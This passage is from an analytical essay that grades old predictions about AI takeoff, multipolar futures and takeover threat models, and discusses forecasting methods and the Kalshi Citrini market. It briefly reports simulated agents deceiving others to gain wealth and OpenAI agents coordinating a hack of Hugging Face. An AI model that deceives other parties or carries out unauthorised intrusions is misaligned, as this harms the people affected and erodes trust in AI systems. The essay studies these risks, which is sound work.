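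Other measurements put open models further behind. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported an average gap of four months since January 2026, slightly wider than in October 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag in computer security skills than in general ability. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones, so the public scores may overstate their ability.

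Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead used the length of task that a model can finish with a 50% success rate, and estimated that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. The task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead lets them handle tasks 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

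These gaps are small compared with those of 2023. On a composite of tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Meta's open Llama 2 scored 39.9, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. By December 2024, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1, close to GPT-4o's 95.5.

Followers catch up partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. A reader of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* pointed out that in 2023 hobbyists were already using GPT-4 to train smaller open models. Open weights give followers more than distillation does, because downloading them copies everything a model has learned at once. But Mozilla found that none of 16 notable open releases included full details of the training data, so rivals can copy the finished models but lack some of the information needed to reproduce them.

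Hanson imagined AI projects trading separate pieces of knowledge, which isn't quite what has happened. Projects often repeat the learning for themselves, so Yudkowsky was partly right about how developers would make progress. But the gains haven't stayed local, as Hanson expected.

A short lag is still weak evidence against a decisive event. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain leads by only a few months, so today's gaps fit that story as well as they fit Hanson's. The likelihood of a decisive event depends on whether a few months' lead becomes more valuable as AI speeds up research.

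### What the leaders keep to themselves

All these comparisons start from the day a model becomes public. Raschka noted that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Epoch AI's list includes an "AI co-mathematician" that Google DeepMind had not released when Epoch AI added it in May 2026. If a company finishes a model three months before selling it, an open model that appears to be three months behind is six months behind, unless its developer is also withholding a model.

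Leading laboratories also use their models for a growing share of their own research. Unlike UberTool, the secretive company that Hanson imagined, they mostly sell their coding tools, even to competitors, so the gains spread. A company that kept a much better model for its own researchers would look more like UberTool, and outsiders would find it hard to tell how far ahead it was.

Computing power is the clearest case of concentration. Epoch AI estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though its data do not cover every owner. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimated that the world total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a small group using desktop computers could hardly keep up with a laboratory.

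A company can have the best model without owning the chips it runs on. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from these large companies, according to Epoch AI. The suppliers share in the gains, as Hanson expected, and can limit what the leader does. Some also sell competing models. This dependence makes a takeover by one company less likely but leaves control with a handful of firms.

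That could change if the top laboratories acquire a much larger share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI found that other organisations use much of it, but that OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. At those rates, OpenAI's share would rise by a third each year. From a hypothetical 10%, it would reach 24% after three years and 56% after six. By then OpenAI would need about 4,000 times its starting computing power, so the trend can't simply continue. In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announced regular estimates of how much computing power five leading developers use, which should make such a shift easier to see.

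A market with several companies can still be concentrated. The newsletter Interconnects counted only four substantial providers of closed models. The market for open models is much more crowded, but most users choose from a few models.

### Copied workers without copied brains

*The Age of Em* wrongly predicted that the machines would be emulated human brains. Nobody has emulated one, and AI that learns from text and pictures has overtaken the effort to do so. But Hanson's economic argument depended mostly on workers that employers could copy cheaply, and those now exist. A company trains a model once and then runs as many copies as it has chips for.

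Some of the book's odder details also have rough equivalents. An AI agent that starts up for one job and then stops resembles a "spur", Hanson's term for a short-lived copy, and what it learned disappears unless somebody saves it. Hanson expected about a thousand clans of identical workers to earn most wages, whereas the AI economy relies on copies of far fewer models.

The biggest difference is who gets paid. Unlike an em, which can turn down a low wage, an AI agent isn't paid, so its developer sets the price. Suppose a model can do a $100 job using $5 of computing. If only one company has such a model, it can charge almost $100. Once a downloadable model can do the job as well, any firm with chips can offer it, and competition pushes the price towards $5.

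There are signs that competition is pushing AI prices down. Interconnects describes very large price cuts once an open model can do a given task, although many customers still pay more for the best model. In September, Mozilla found that the best open model was three points behind the leader on one index and cost 60% as much. However, Epoch AI reported in June that demand for AI output seemed to be growing much faster than supply. A shortage of chips would keep prices above running costs, and the chips' owners would receive the difference.

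None of this tests Hanson's claim that wages in general would fall close to the cost of hardware, because such a fall requires machines that can replace people at nearly everything. Growth is also far slower than in the book. If each chip supported a fixed number of AI workers, their population would have been doubling every seven months, whereas Hanson's economy doubles about every month. Better software raises the effective number of workers, but the rest of the economy has grown more slowly.

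Caplan, who disagreed with the book, thought employers would search for docile people to copy. AI companies don't have to, because they can train a model to follow instructions, though not always reliably. Hanson's chapters on how ems would love, vote and swear depended on ems being human, so language models don't test those predictions.

### Many services, few models

Drexler's picture of AI as a collection of services fits the way companies sell it. Customers buy coding help, translation or research by the task, and no single product marked the arrival of general AI. His report is less accurate about the underlying technology, since the same general model often does all three.

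Epoch AI lists GPT-5.4 in nano, mini, ordinary and Pro versions, and tested many models at several levels of effort. These versions differ mainly in how much computing they use, which resembles Drexler's idea of giving each task a budget, but not his idea of giving each task its own specialist. Developers do make some specialised models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex for programming, but Codex comes from the same family as GPT-5.4.

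Specialists could still become more important. Tomašev and colleagues argued in 2025 that general intelligence might first appear as a "patchwork" of cooperating agents, none of them fully general. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) summarises their economic reason, which is that the largest models cost more than most tasks are worth, so customers have reason to use cheaper specialists. This is close to Drexler's argument about the division of labour. But general models are getting cheaper, which weakens the case for specialists because each one has to save enough money to justify building it.

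Drexler also saw little practical reason to build agents with wide-ranging goals. Businesses clearly want agents of some kind, since 35% of enterprises in a survey Ruan cites had adopted them within two years and another 44% planned to. The figures don't show how many of those agents have wide-ranging goals.

### Populations of agents

Until recently, societies of interacting AIs existed only in fiction and theory. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is an early real example. Ruan reports more than 770,000 registered agents. About 90,700 of them (about 12%) were active during the first three weeks that Yee and Sharma (2026) analysed.

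The figures show that very large numbers of agents can exchange messages in public, but not how many of those agents were independent, since one person can run several and tell them what to post. Posting also isn't trade. An agent economy in Critch's sense would need agents that hold money, make binding deals and keep operating when their owners lose interest.

A simulation called La Serenissima (2025) came closer to trade, although its economy was artificial. Ruan reports that 31.4% of its agents began deceiving others during crises without being explicitly rewarded for it. The deceivers accumulated wealth 234% faster than honest agents. If real markets worked the same way, competition could favour dishonest agents even if most developers tried to build honest ones.

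Ruan blames the lack of institutions to punish cheating. The percentages alone can't establish that, because it would require comparing the same economy with and without enforcement. Ruan took both sets of figures from other people's research and works for the NetX Foundation, which is designing a blockchain system to provide such enforcement. The simulation is relevant to Hanson's hope that AIs would uphold property rights because they needed them, since a large minority of the AIs in it did better by cheating.

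The OpenAI agents that coordinated the hack of Hugging Face are better evidence about the real world, but they shared a developer. Little is yet known about whether agents from rival companies would cooperate as readily, trade honestly or get in one another's way.

### The claims in December 2026

Most of the 2023 verdicts still hold if we apply 1a3orn's test of surprise to the newer evidence, but the one on human knowledge is now harder to decide. Models still start by learning from human writing, but they now prove new mathematical results, so they can go beyond what people taught them.

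| Claim | Author and year | Present evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc is a promising approach | Hanson, 2008 | AI learned from ordinary text instead | Wrong |
| Emulations are slightly more likely than hand-written AI to come first | Hanson, 2008 | No human emulation exists | Almost certainly wrong |
| AIs will struggle to share what they learn | Yudkowsky, 2008 | Weights and answers are easy to copy; single facts are not | Mostly wrong |
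| Improvements will stay within one project | Yudkowsky, 2008 | Open models are roughly three to ten months behind | Wrong so far |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Yudkowsky, 2008–2013 | Both improved, and leading models need huge numbers of chips | Mostly wrong |
| The right design can do without most human knowledge | Yudkowsky, 2011 | True of Go; language models start from human text | Unclear |
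| One AI will outgrow everyone else within weeks | Yudkowsky, 2008 | No case yet; laboratories are automating research | Unclear |
| Cheap copies will do most work and set wages | Hanson, 1994 and 2016 | Copyable workers exist but cannot yet replace people at everything | Unclear |
| Advanced AI will arrive as many services | Drexler, 2019 | Companies sell it by the task, with a few general models underneath | Partly right |
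| There is little practical reason to build general agents | Drexler, 2019 | Demand for agents is strong; demand for open-ended goals is unknown | Unclear |

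## Why these futures are seldom scored or treated as forecasts

1a3orn had to search some 700 pages of debate for claims from 2008 that later events could support or contradict. A story with dates takes far less work to grade. In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay that describes each year from 2022 to 2026. One reader graded the first three years in about an hour.

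| Work | Offered as | Dates | Probability | Graded against events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Age of Em* | A baseline for others to vary | A rough century | At least 1% for ems | Impossible without ems |
| *Reframing Superintelligence* | An argument about how AI develops | None | None | Informally, by Drexler in 2023 |
| Critch's production web | A story | "Someday" | None | No date to check |
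| *Gradual Disempowerment* | An argument about a risk | None | None | No date to check |
| *AI Pathways* | Plausible futures, not predictions | 2035 | None | Too early |
| The Citrini memo | A scenario, not a prediction | Months, up to June 2028 | 10–15%, from van Geelen | First figures fell due in October 2026 |
| *What 2026 Looks Like* | The most realistic account Kokotajlo could manage | Years | No overall figure | Yes |
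| *AI 2027* | An attempt at predictive accuracy | Months | For some milestones | Yes, repeatedly |

These futures are seldom scored, but there are exceptions. Caplan tested five pages of *The Age of Em*, but against his own judgement as an economist rather than against events. In 2024, Critch attached dates and a 50% probability to gradual human extinction, but he did so in a separate post, three years after his stories. Kokotajlo wrote or led both of the well-graded works in the table, so part of the contrast may come from his unusual willingness to forecast.

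### The record of *What 2026 Looks Like* and *AI 2027*

For *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a LessWrong author picked out 35 predictions from Kokotajlo's sections on 2022 to 2024.

| Year described | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The post gives totals of 8 and 6 for the last two columns, but its rows add up to 9 and 7. The share that came true fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. The grader relied mostly on intuition and revised several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo. Scott Alexander had reached a similar verdict in Astral Codex Ten, writing that the essay could pass for a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history.

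The grader's impression was that Kokotajlo did better on technology than on society. Kokotajlo's own review, in Collier's (2026) interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, fits that impression. He had foreseen AI agents built from several cooperating models, which he called "bureaucracies", and an American fight with China over chips, though he expected it in 2024 and it began in 2022. But he had also expected a flood of AI propaganda that would sort people into political groups, each with its own separate technology, and he told Collier that he had basically missed on this. That was the part of his essay most like a future with many groups, no leader and no decisive moment.

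*AI 2027* has had more graders. In autumn 2025, an outsider wrote in *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) that events were about a month behind the story. Lifland and Kokotajlo were harsher in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the story's pace, while most of the descriptive claims were on schedule. The best score on one coding test was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the $18 billion they had expected. Lifland and Kokotajlo got the 65% figure by averaging by category, because seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power. Counting each prediction equally gives 75%.

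In April 2026 the independent *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track. Four were behind, 13 were "emerging", and nine were not yet testable. Most predictions about ability were running late, while several about security had come true early.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had raised their own estimate of the pace to 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. But they had dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 test scores, so the increase doesn't show that real progress was catching up with their story. They counted the story's account of China pooling its AI projects in mid-2026 as a miss. Their largest numerical error was about how prominent AI would become in public opinion, although they suspected they had picked a poor survey to measure it.

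A figure such as 65% measures how fast the world is moving along the story's path, so it assumes that the path is right. At that speed, the takeoff that *AI 2027* places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. A percentage can't show that events have taken a different path, which is the most relevant kind of error for a multipolar future. The story gives OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months, but in February Lifland and Kokotajlo put the real gap between the top American companies at zero to two months. A reader replied that no company was clearly ahead, because each led at something different, and asked how they could grade a lead without naming the leader.

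Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted human-level AI by 2027 and a race with China, has also been scored. A 2026 scorecard, also titled *Situational Awareness*, lists three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that open models would fade.

These grades don't cover the rapid self-improvement or the committee's choice, the parts of *AI 2027* that people argue about most. The record supports taking Kokotajlo seriously about the next two or three years of technology, but much less so about the endings.

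### What makes a future hard to grade

Several features of the multipolar accounts could explain why so few people have graded them, and the evidence for each is uneven.

Many of these futures are harder to score because they describe a state of the world instead of a series of dated events. Hanson's em economy, for example, has low wages, crowded cities and powerful clans, but no events tied to particular days. Such a description can still be checked, for instance by seeing whether wages are close to the cost of hardware. But without a deadline, a supporter can always answer "not yet". 1a3orn's test of surprise avoided this problem, but readers disputed several of the verdicts.

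Some accounts depend on a technology that may never arrive. If nobody ever emulates a brain, Hanson's claims about how ems would live are neither right nor wrong. This is a good explanation for *The Age of Em* but a poor one for the other accounts, because Drexler, Critch and Citrini all wrote about AI that companies were already developing. Forecasts about leading laboratories are often conditional too. Since August, the AI Futures Project has given its dates on the assumption that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a government slowdown would also leave those forecasts unscored.

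A more serious problem is that many outcomes fit the same process. In one of Kulveit and colleagues' models, wages rise during early automation and collapse later, so a good year for wages is not evidence against it. A prediction is a better test when believers and sceptics give it very different probabilities. Suppose believers in gradual disempowerment give a 95% chance that more European businesses will use AI next year, and sceptics give 90%. If it happens, a reader who thought the believers had a 50% chance of being right should raise that to only 51% (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90)). If believers gave a 40% chance that wages would fall below half of GDP by some date, and sceptics gave 5%, the same reader would move to 89% if it happened. The multipolar accounts contain many claims like the one about businesses and few like the one about wages. The race stories do better, but they can be made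 to fit almost any delay by adjusting their pace afterwards.

A scenario with no decisive moment also gives people no occasion to check it. Graders of *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* used anniversaries and the dates in the text, which suggests that dates help. This is only a correlation, though, and the dated works had other advantages. *AI 2027* comes from a forecasting organisation that has graded itself twice. That organisation also helped write Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which reports on a survey that tracks something close to the *AI 2027* worldview. Forecasters in the survey overestimated scores on the coding test and underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. Nobody has had the same professional reason to grade the production web scenario.

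Stories are also more likely to be graded if they seem to be coming true. People graded *What 2026 Looks Like* after it had begun to look prescient, and similar essays that failed quickly may never have been graded. Its 19 correct predictions out of 35 are therefore a poor guide to how accurate stories with dated predictions are in general.

### Why added detail can make a story seem likelier

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a single, outspoken and very bright woman who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. They asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Most of the students (85%) chose the longer description, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

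Tversky and Kahneman then asked 245 students in April 1982 for predictions about 1983. Half estimated the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the probability of an earthquake in California causing such a flood. The average estimates (geometric means) were 2.2% for any such flood and 3.1% for one caused by a California earthquake.

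Professionals did no better. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul that July, 115 participants, most of them working analysts, estimated the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Those asked about the break alone gave it 0.14%, while those asked about the break together with a Russian invasion of Poland gave the pair 0.47%. The invasion supplied a reason for the break. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred, and that this higher number then raises their estimate for both together.

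People make the conjunction error less often when they think in terms of bets. Only 56% made it when they had to choose which description of Linda to bet on, and *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment* (Charness, Karni and Levin, 2009) found that mild incentives reduced it significantly. Tversky and Kahneman guessed that a bet draws attention to the cases in which one description wins and the other loses. Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version, so could not make that comparison. Readers of a scenario such as *AI 2027* also see only one version, without a less detailed one beside it. The LessWrong essay *Conjunction Fallacy* therefore asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds. The experiments used single sentences, so they don't test whether the results extend to scenarios of many pages, though that is a reasonable inference.

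A story can be very unlikely even when each of its steps is more likely than not. If it needs five independent steps and each has a 60% chance, the chance of all five is 0.6⁵, or about 7.8%.

Steps in a real story usually depend on one another. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each step has a 90% chance if it is fast and a 30% chance if it is slow. Each step still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance of all five is now (0.9⁵ + 0.3⁵) / 2, or about 30%. The chance of all five can't exceed 60%, even if the steps are perfectly correlated. If the author meant that each step has a 60% chance *given that the earlier ones have happened*, the 60% figures already include the dependence, and the chance of all five is 7.8% again.

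If a story has five steps, each with a 60% chance overall, an average of three will come true, whether or not the steps are linked. A grader who counts correct predictions could therefore give the story 60% even if it had less than a one-in-ten chance of happening as written. Likewise, when a scorecard lists half of a scenario as on track, the full scenario may still be unlikely.

This counts against detailed plots of both kinds. *AI 2027* depends on a theft, a leak and a vote, while the Citrini memo depends on layoffs cutting spending, lower spending causing loan defaults, and defaults bringing down insurers. But a claim that many routes lead to the same result has an advantage over any single plot. With three independent routes, each with a 7.8% chance, the chance of at least one happening is about 22%. Critch's versions of the production web make this kind of claim. Tversky and Kahneman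 warned that scenarios lead people to favour one chain of likely steps over an equally probable outcome that could happen in many unlikely ways. Readers may therefore underrate a robust process because no single account of it is convincing.

Kokotajlo accepts the arithmetic, but he told Collier that he still writes stories because doing so forces him to find out whether the steps fit together. He also thinks that people arguing about abstractions such as "multipolar versus unipolar" often misunderstand each other until each tells a concrete story.

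### Experiments on stories and belief

There is little direct evidence that a vivid story about one laboratory convinces people more than an account of wages and contracts. The closest test is Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts. Field randomly assigned each expert one of four texts: an essay by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article about AI that did not mention catastrophe. The experts rated nine statements before and after reading. Their opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but Field found no significant difference between the texts. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect. The texts differed in author and argument as well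 as form.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views of it. Of 815 people, some read about AI systems that "think" and "make decisions", and others read the same material without the human comparisons. The wording made little or no difference to their views. A separate group of 97 read articles about the dangers of AI, and their views changed substantially. This suggests that a single reading can shift opinion, but that making the AI sound like a character does not, at least in the short term.

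A third set of experiments concerned policy problems other than AI. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people use an AI to help write a story about their own lives. In one experiment with 1,007 people, the story began with a 14-month wait for a medical appointment, caused by cuts to grants for training specialists. Like the harms in gradual accounts of AI, this one is slow and institutional, with no villain. Writing the story made the problem feel 0.36 standard deviations closer than reading an expert's story did, but moved support for science funding by only 0.16. A second experiment, about a cyberattack on satellites, produced nearly the same gain in closeness (0.38) and a much larger change in attitudes (0.54). Diffuse harms can evidently be made personal, but Ashkinaze and colleagues did not ask whether they also seem more probable.

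### A widely read future without a protagonist

Another common explanation is that journalists and officials need a central character to follow. *AI 2027* centers on a fictional company, OpenBrain, and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. But the senators may have wanted to hear from him because he is a former OpenAI employee who left in a public dispute.

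The Citrini memo is the best counter-example. It has no leading laboratory and no hero, and Citrini Research told readers at the start that it was not a prediction. Citadel Securities still answered it with current statistics, as if it were a forecast. Linas, in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, reported that 16 million people read the memo on X and that more than a dozen news outlets covered it by the end of the Monday after it appeared.

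A future can therefore reach millions of readers without a protagonist. The memo instead had dates, precise figures, the names of real companies and an audience with money in those companies. It also appeared when investors were already nervous, and the well-known investor Michael Burry shared it. We can only guess which of these mattered, because they all occurred together. Researchers could separate some of them by writing four accounts of the same wave of layoffs, with or without a central character and with or without dates. They could give each account to randomly chosen readers and ask those readers how probable the layoffs are and whether they would share the account.

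## Turning such a future into questions that can be answered

Nobody could name the day a production web begins, so nobody can score the story as a whole, but forecasters can score smaller claims that would be more likely if it were coming true. In 2020 the foresight consultant Peter Scoblic and the political scientist Philip Tetlock proposed doing this for scenarios in general. They thought that scenarios cover too much of the future to guide a decision and that single forecasts cover too little. They suggested writing several scenarios, then asking forecasters a cluster of short-term questions whose answers would show early which scenario was emerging. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) uses the pandemic as an example. If forecasters doubted that an effective vaccine could be distributed by the following spring, a government would be wise to plan for a long disruption.

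In the interview *The Only Winning Move* (2020), Scoblic added that the questions in a cluster should not be correlated, because forecasters would then be looking for the same thing in two places. He also warned that people often watch for the wrong signs. For instance, journalists ignored the 2012 paper on the gene-editing method CRISPR, which later won its discoverers a Nobel Prize.

### A trial with three scenarios

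The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, tried a simplified version the same year. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) describes three scenarios for 2025. In two, tension between the United States and China rises, with the American AI industry booming in one and declining in the other. In the third, tension falls and the industry booms. The paper lists trends that would come before each scenario, such as growing defence spending on AI, and statistics to represent each trend. Forecasters predicted these statistics on CSET's platform, Foretell, which had about 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students.

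Page and colleagues then measured how far the crowd expected each statistic to depart from its past trend. They divided the gap between the crowd's forecast and a projection from past data by the width of the projection's 95% confidence interval. The crowd expected trade with China in 2021 to be $142 billion below the projection, and the interval was $156 billion wide, so the departure was 0.9. Three other signs of tension scored 1.1, 0.5 and 0, so the four averaged about 0.6.

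These forecasts favoured the two scenarios with rising tension and more defence spending on AI. CSET's *Crowd Outperforms Projections from Historical Data in Early Results* compared forecasts for the first 16 statistics with the actual outcomes. The crowd's average error was 0.34 on this scale, against 0.56 for projections from historical data. The crowd did better on eight statistics, worse on three and about the same on five.

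But the crowd expected defence spending on AI to exceed the projection, and spending fell below it. This was one of the two trends behind the verdict on the scenarios, so a crowd can be fairly accurate overall and still misjudge an important sign. The sample was small, and some questions stayed open after the period they covered had begun. Measuring the crowd's errors also doesn't test whether the chosen statistics were good signs of the scenarios.

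Foretell later moved to the University of Maryland and then to the research organisation RAND, which has since closed it. Its archive has scores for 298 of its 409 questions. Foretell's team also worked with the forecasting platform Metaculus on a newer version of the method. In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* (2026), Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman recommend feeding the forecasts back into the scenarios, and rethinking a scenario when an answer contradicts one of its main assumptions.

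### Choosing questions by what an answer would change

The answer to a good question should be able to change somebody's mind. Suppose a reader thinks the production web has a 10% chance of happening and is considering two questions about it.

| | Chance of a yes | Belief after a yes | Belief after a no | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 20% | 30% | 5% | 8 points |
| Question B | 1% | 60% | 9.5% | 1 point |

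A yes to question B would be more dramatic, but it is so unlikely that the reader should expect to learn more from question A. Forecasters call the amount they expect to learn from a question its value of information.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used a measure of this kind to choose questions about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They asked 21 experts and three "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records, which earlier events would change their estimates. They turned these events into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how much each answer would change their own views. Among questions with answers due by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The comparison somewhat favored their questions, because the platforms had not been trying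 to find informative ones.

Even the best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths, would have removed only 6.3% of the uncertainty on average. The second best, at 3.6%, concerns something close to gradual disempowerment. It resolves yes if, by 2030, AI systems in some country do any of several things, such as keeping 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election or freezing the assets of 1% of the population for over a year. These thresholds make a vague worry checkable, but they would miss a slower loss of influence in which everyone could still vote but their votes had less effect at each election.

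A reader of the researchers' forum summary asked why the experts thought such an event would make extinction more likely, since it might frighten governments into acting. The researchers replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that worried participants in a related study expected that a warning event that killed many people would reduce the danger. So people can agree that an event is worth watching for but disagree about whether it would raise or lower the risk.

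The superforecasters spent no more than a minute on each question. Their answers show how much they expected to change their minds, and nobody can compare that with how much they actually do until the questions start to resolve. The method also took a lot of labour. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models write and resolve large numbers of questions, which could reduce that labour.

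### Kalshi's market on the Citrini scenario

Traders have already bet on one future with no central actor. Kalshi, an American exchange for contracts on future events, opened a market on the Citrini memo's scenario on 25 February 2026, three days after the memo appeared. A "yes" contract pays $1 if at least three of five conditions occur. Solflare's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?* reproduces the rules, which count any figures released after the contract was issued and before July 2028.

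| Condition | Would the 2008–09 financial crisis have met it? |
|---|---|
| Unemployment above 10% in a monthly report | No, it peaked at 10.0% |
| S&P 500 more than 30% below its close on the day of issue | Yes |
| Zillow's home value index down more than 10% in a year in New York, Los Angeles, San Francisco, Chicago, Houston or Phoenix | Yes |
| Labour's share of gross domestic income below 50% in the first estimate for any quarter | No |
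| Consumer prices lower than a year earlier in a monthly report | Yes |

None of the five conditions refers to AI, and an ordinary financial crisis could meet three of them. The price therefore measures the chance of a certain kind of severe economic downturn, whatever its cause. The labour share condition best distinguishes Citrini's story from a normal recession, because profits usually fall faster than pay when a recession begins, but the contract can pay out even if that condition isn't met.

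The future the memo describes would only just qualify. It meets the conditions on unemployment, San Francisco house prices and the labour share, but the 10.2% unemployment figure comes out on 30 June 2028, the last day that counts. The memo's stock-market crash might not qualify, because the contract measures the fall from the day it is issued. If shares first rose 15% and then fell 38%, they would end up 29% below their starting level.

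At first traders put the chance at about one in ten. By March, Kalshi reported a price above 30% and more than $14 million in trading. The price then stayed between 26% and 32%, and was 29% in June, according to Octagon AI. Van Geelen had put the chance of his scenario at perhaps 10–15%. The market price isn't directly comparable with his estimate, because traders also had to allow for crashes with other causes.

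The price may not match what traders believe either. Someone with a portfolio of technology shares might pay 30 cents for a contract they think has a 25% chance, because it would pay out when they needed the money. Five separate contracts would have been more informative than one, because they would have shown whether traders feared for jobs or only for share prices. Traders could add a sixth on whether unemployment was rising fastest in the occupations most exposed to AI.

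### What economists and other forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute, which developed the conditional trees, asked about the economy more directly in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. It surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, the economists gave a 14% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots can do nearly all industrial work.

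In that rapid scenario, they expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6% to 59.1% by 2030 and 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of the long-run fall to AI. They expected the richest tenth of Americans to own 75% of the country's wealth in 2030 and 80% in 2050. Yet they forecast annual growth of only 3.5% and unemployment of about 6%, far below the 10% in Kalshi's contract. Forecasters disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. Citrini and *AI as Normal Technology* disagree about much the same thing.

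The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular survey, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes. In summer 2026, the median expert expected rich economies to be growing by 5% a year in 2050 if AI progress was rapid, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%, according to *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Even 10% growth would double output only about every seven years, whereas Hanson's em economy doubles every month. The panel also expected average life satisfaction to barely change.

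These answers depend on how the institute worded its scenarios. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* objects that even the "slow progress" scenario contains contested claims, including one about household robots. Forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a general household robot until mid-2032. Respondents who expect less progress than the slow scenario describes have no option to choose, so the survey may make progress look more certain than respondents think it is.

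Growth and wealth figures also can't show whether companies still need human managers or customers, which is what matters in the production web. The panel's written answers come closer to answering this. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some forecasters argued that AI agents would let companies increase their revenue dramatically without hiring more people.

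### Six questions about the production web

The following invented questions cover purchasing, management, staffing, customers, competition and law. A yes to any of the first five would be evidence against a rival account of the future, and a yes to the sixth would be evidence against the production web itself.

| | Question | Source and last date for evidence | A yes counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
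| 1 | In 2029, will at least 10% of EU businesses let software choose suppliers and pay them without human approval? | Eurostat's business survey, with a new question added; 30 June 2030 | *AI as Normal Technology*, in which companies reorganise slowly |
| 2 | Will Britain or Germany let a company operate with no human director? | Statutes in force on 31 December 2030 | Futures in which the law keeps a person responsible for every company |
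| 3 | Will a listed American company have revenue above $1 billion in 2029 and fewer than 20 employees, counting any that its affiliates employ for it? | Annual reports; 30 June 2030 | The Tool AI future, in which AI mostly assists people |
| 4 | In any year from 2027 to 2030, will American household spending be below 60% of GDP while real GDP grows by at least 3%? | The Bureau of Economic Analysis's first full-year estimates; 31 March 2031 | Citrini's crash, in which weak spending shrinks output |
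| 5 | Will four separately owned developers each have a model within five points of the top score on Epoch AI's capability index? | Epoch AI's index on 31 December 2029 | *AI 2027*, in which one laboratory pulls ahead |
| 6 | Will an EU law require a person to approve any contract above a set value that software negotiates? | Laws in force on 31 December 2030 | The production web, in which competition loosens the rules |

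The sixth question is included because a fair test needs at least one question that could count against the story. Several terms still need definitions. For example, the third question should exclude investment funds, which can have large revenues and very few staff for reasons unrelated to AI.

Suppose a believer in the production web and a sceptic each give a probability that the answer to a question will be yes. The Brier score for each forecast is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no.

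| Question | Outcome | Believer's forecast | Believer's score | Sceptic's forecast | Sceptic's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 20% | 0.64 |
| 2 | No | 20% | 0.04 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| 3 | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 20% | 0.64 |
| 4 | No | 20% | 0.04 | 5% | 0.0025 |
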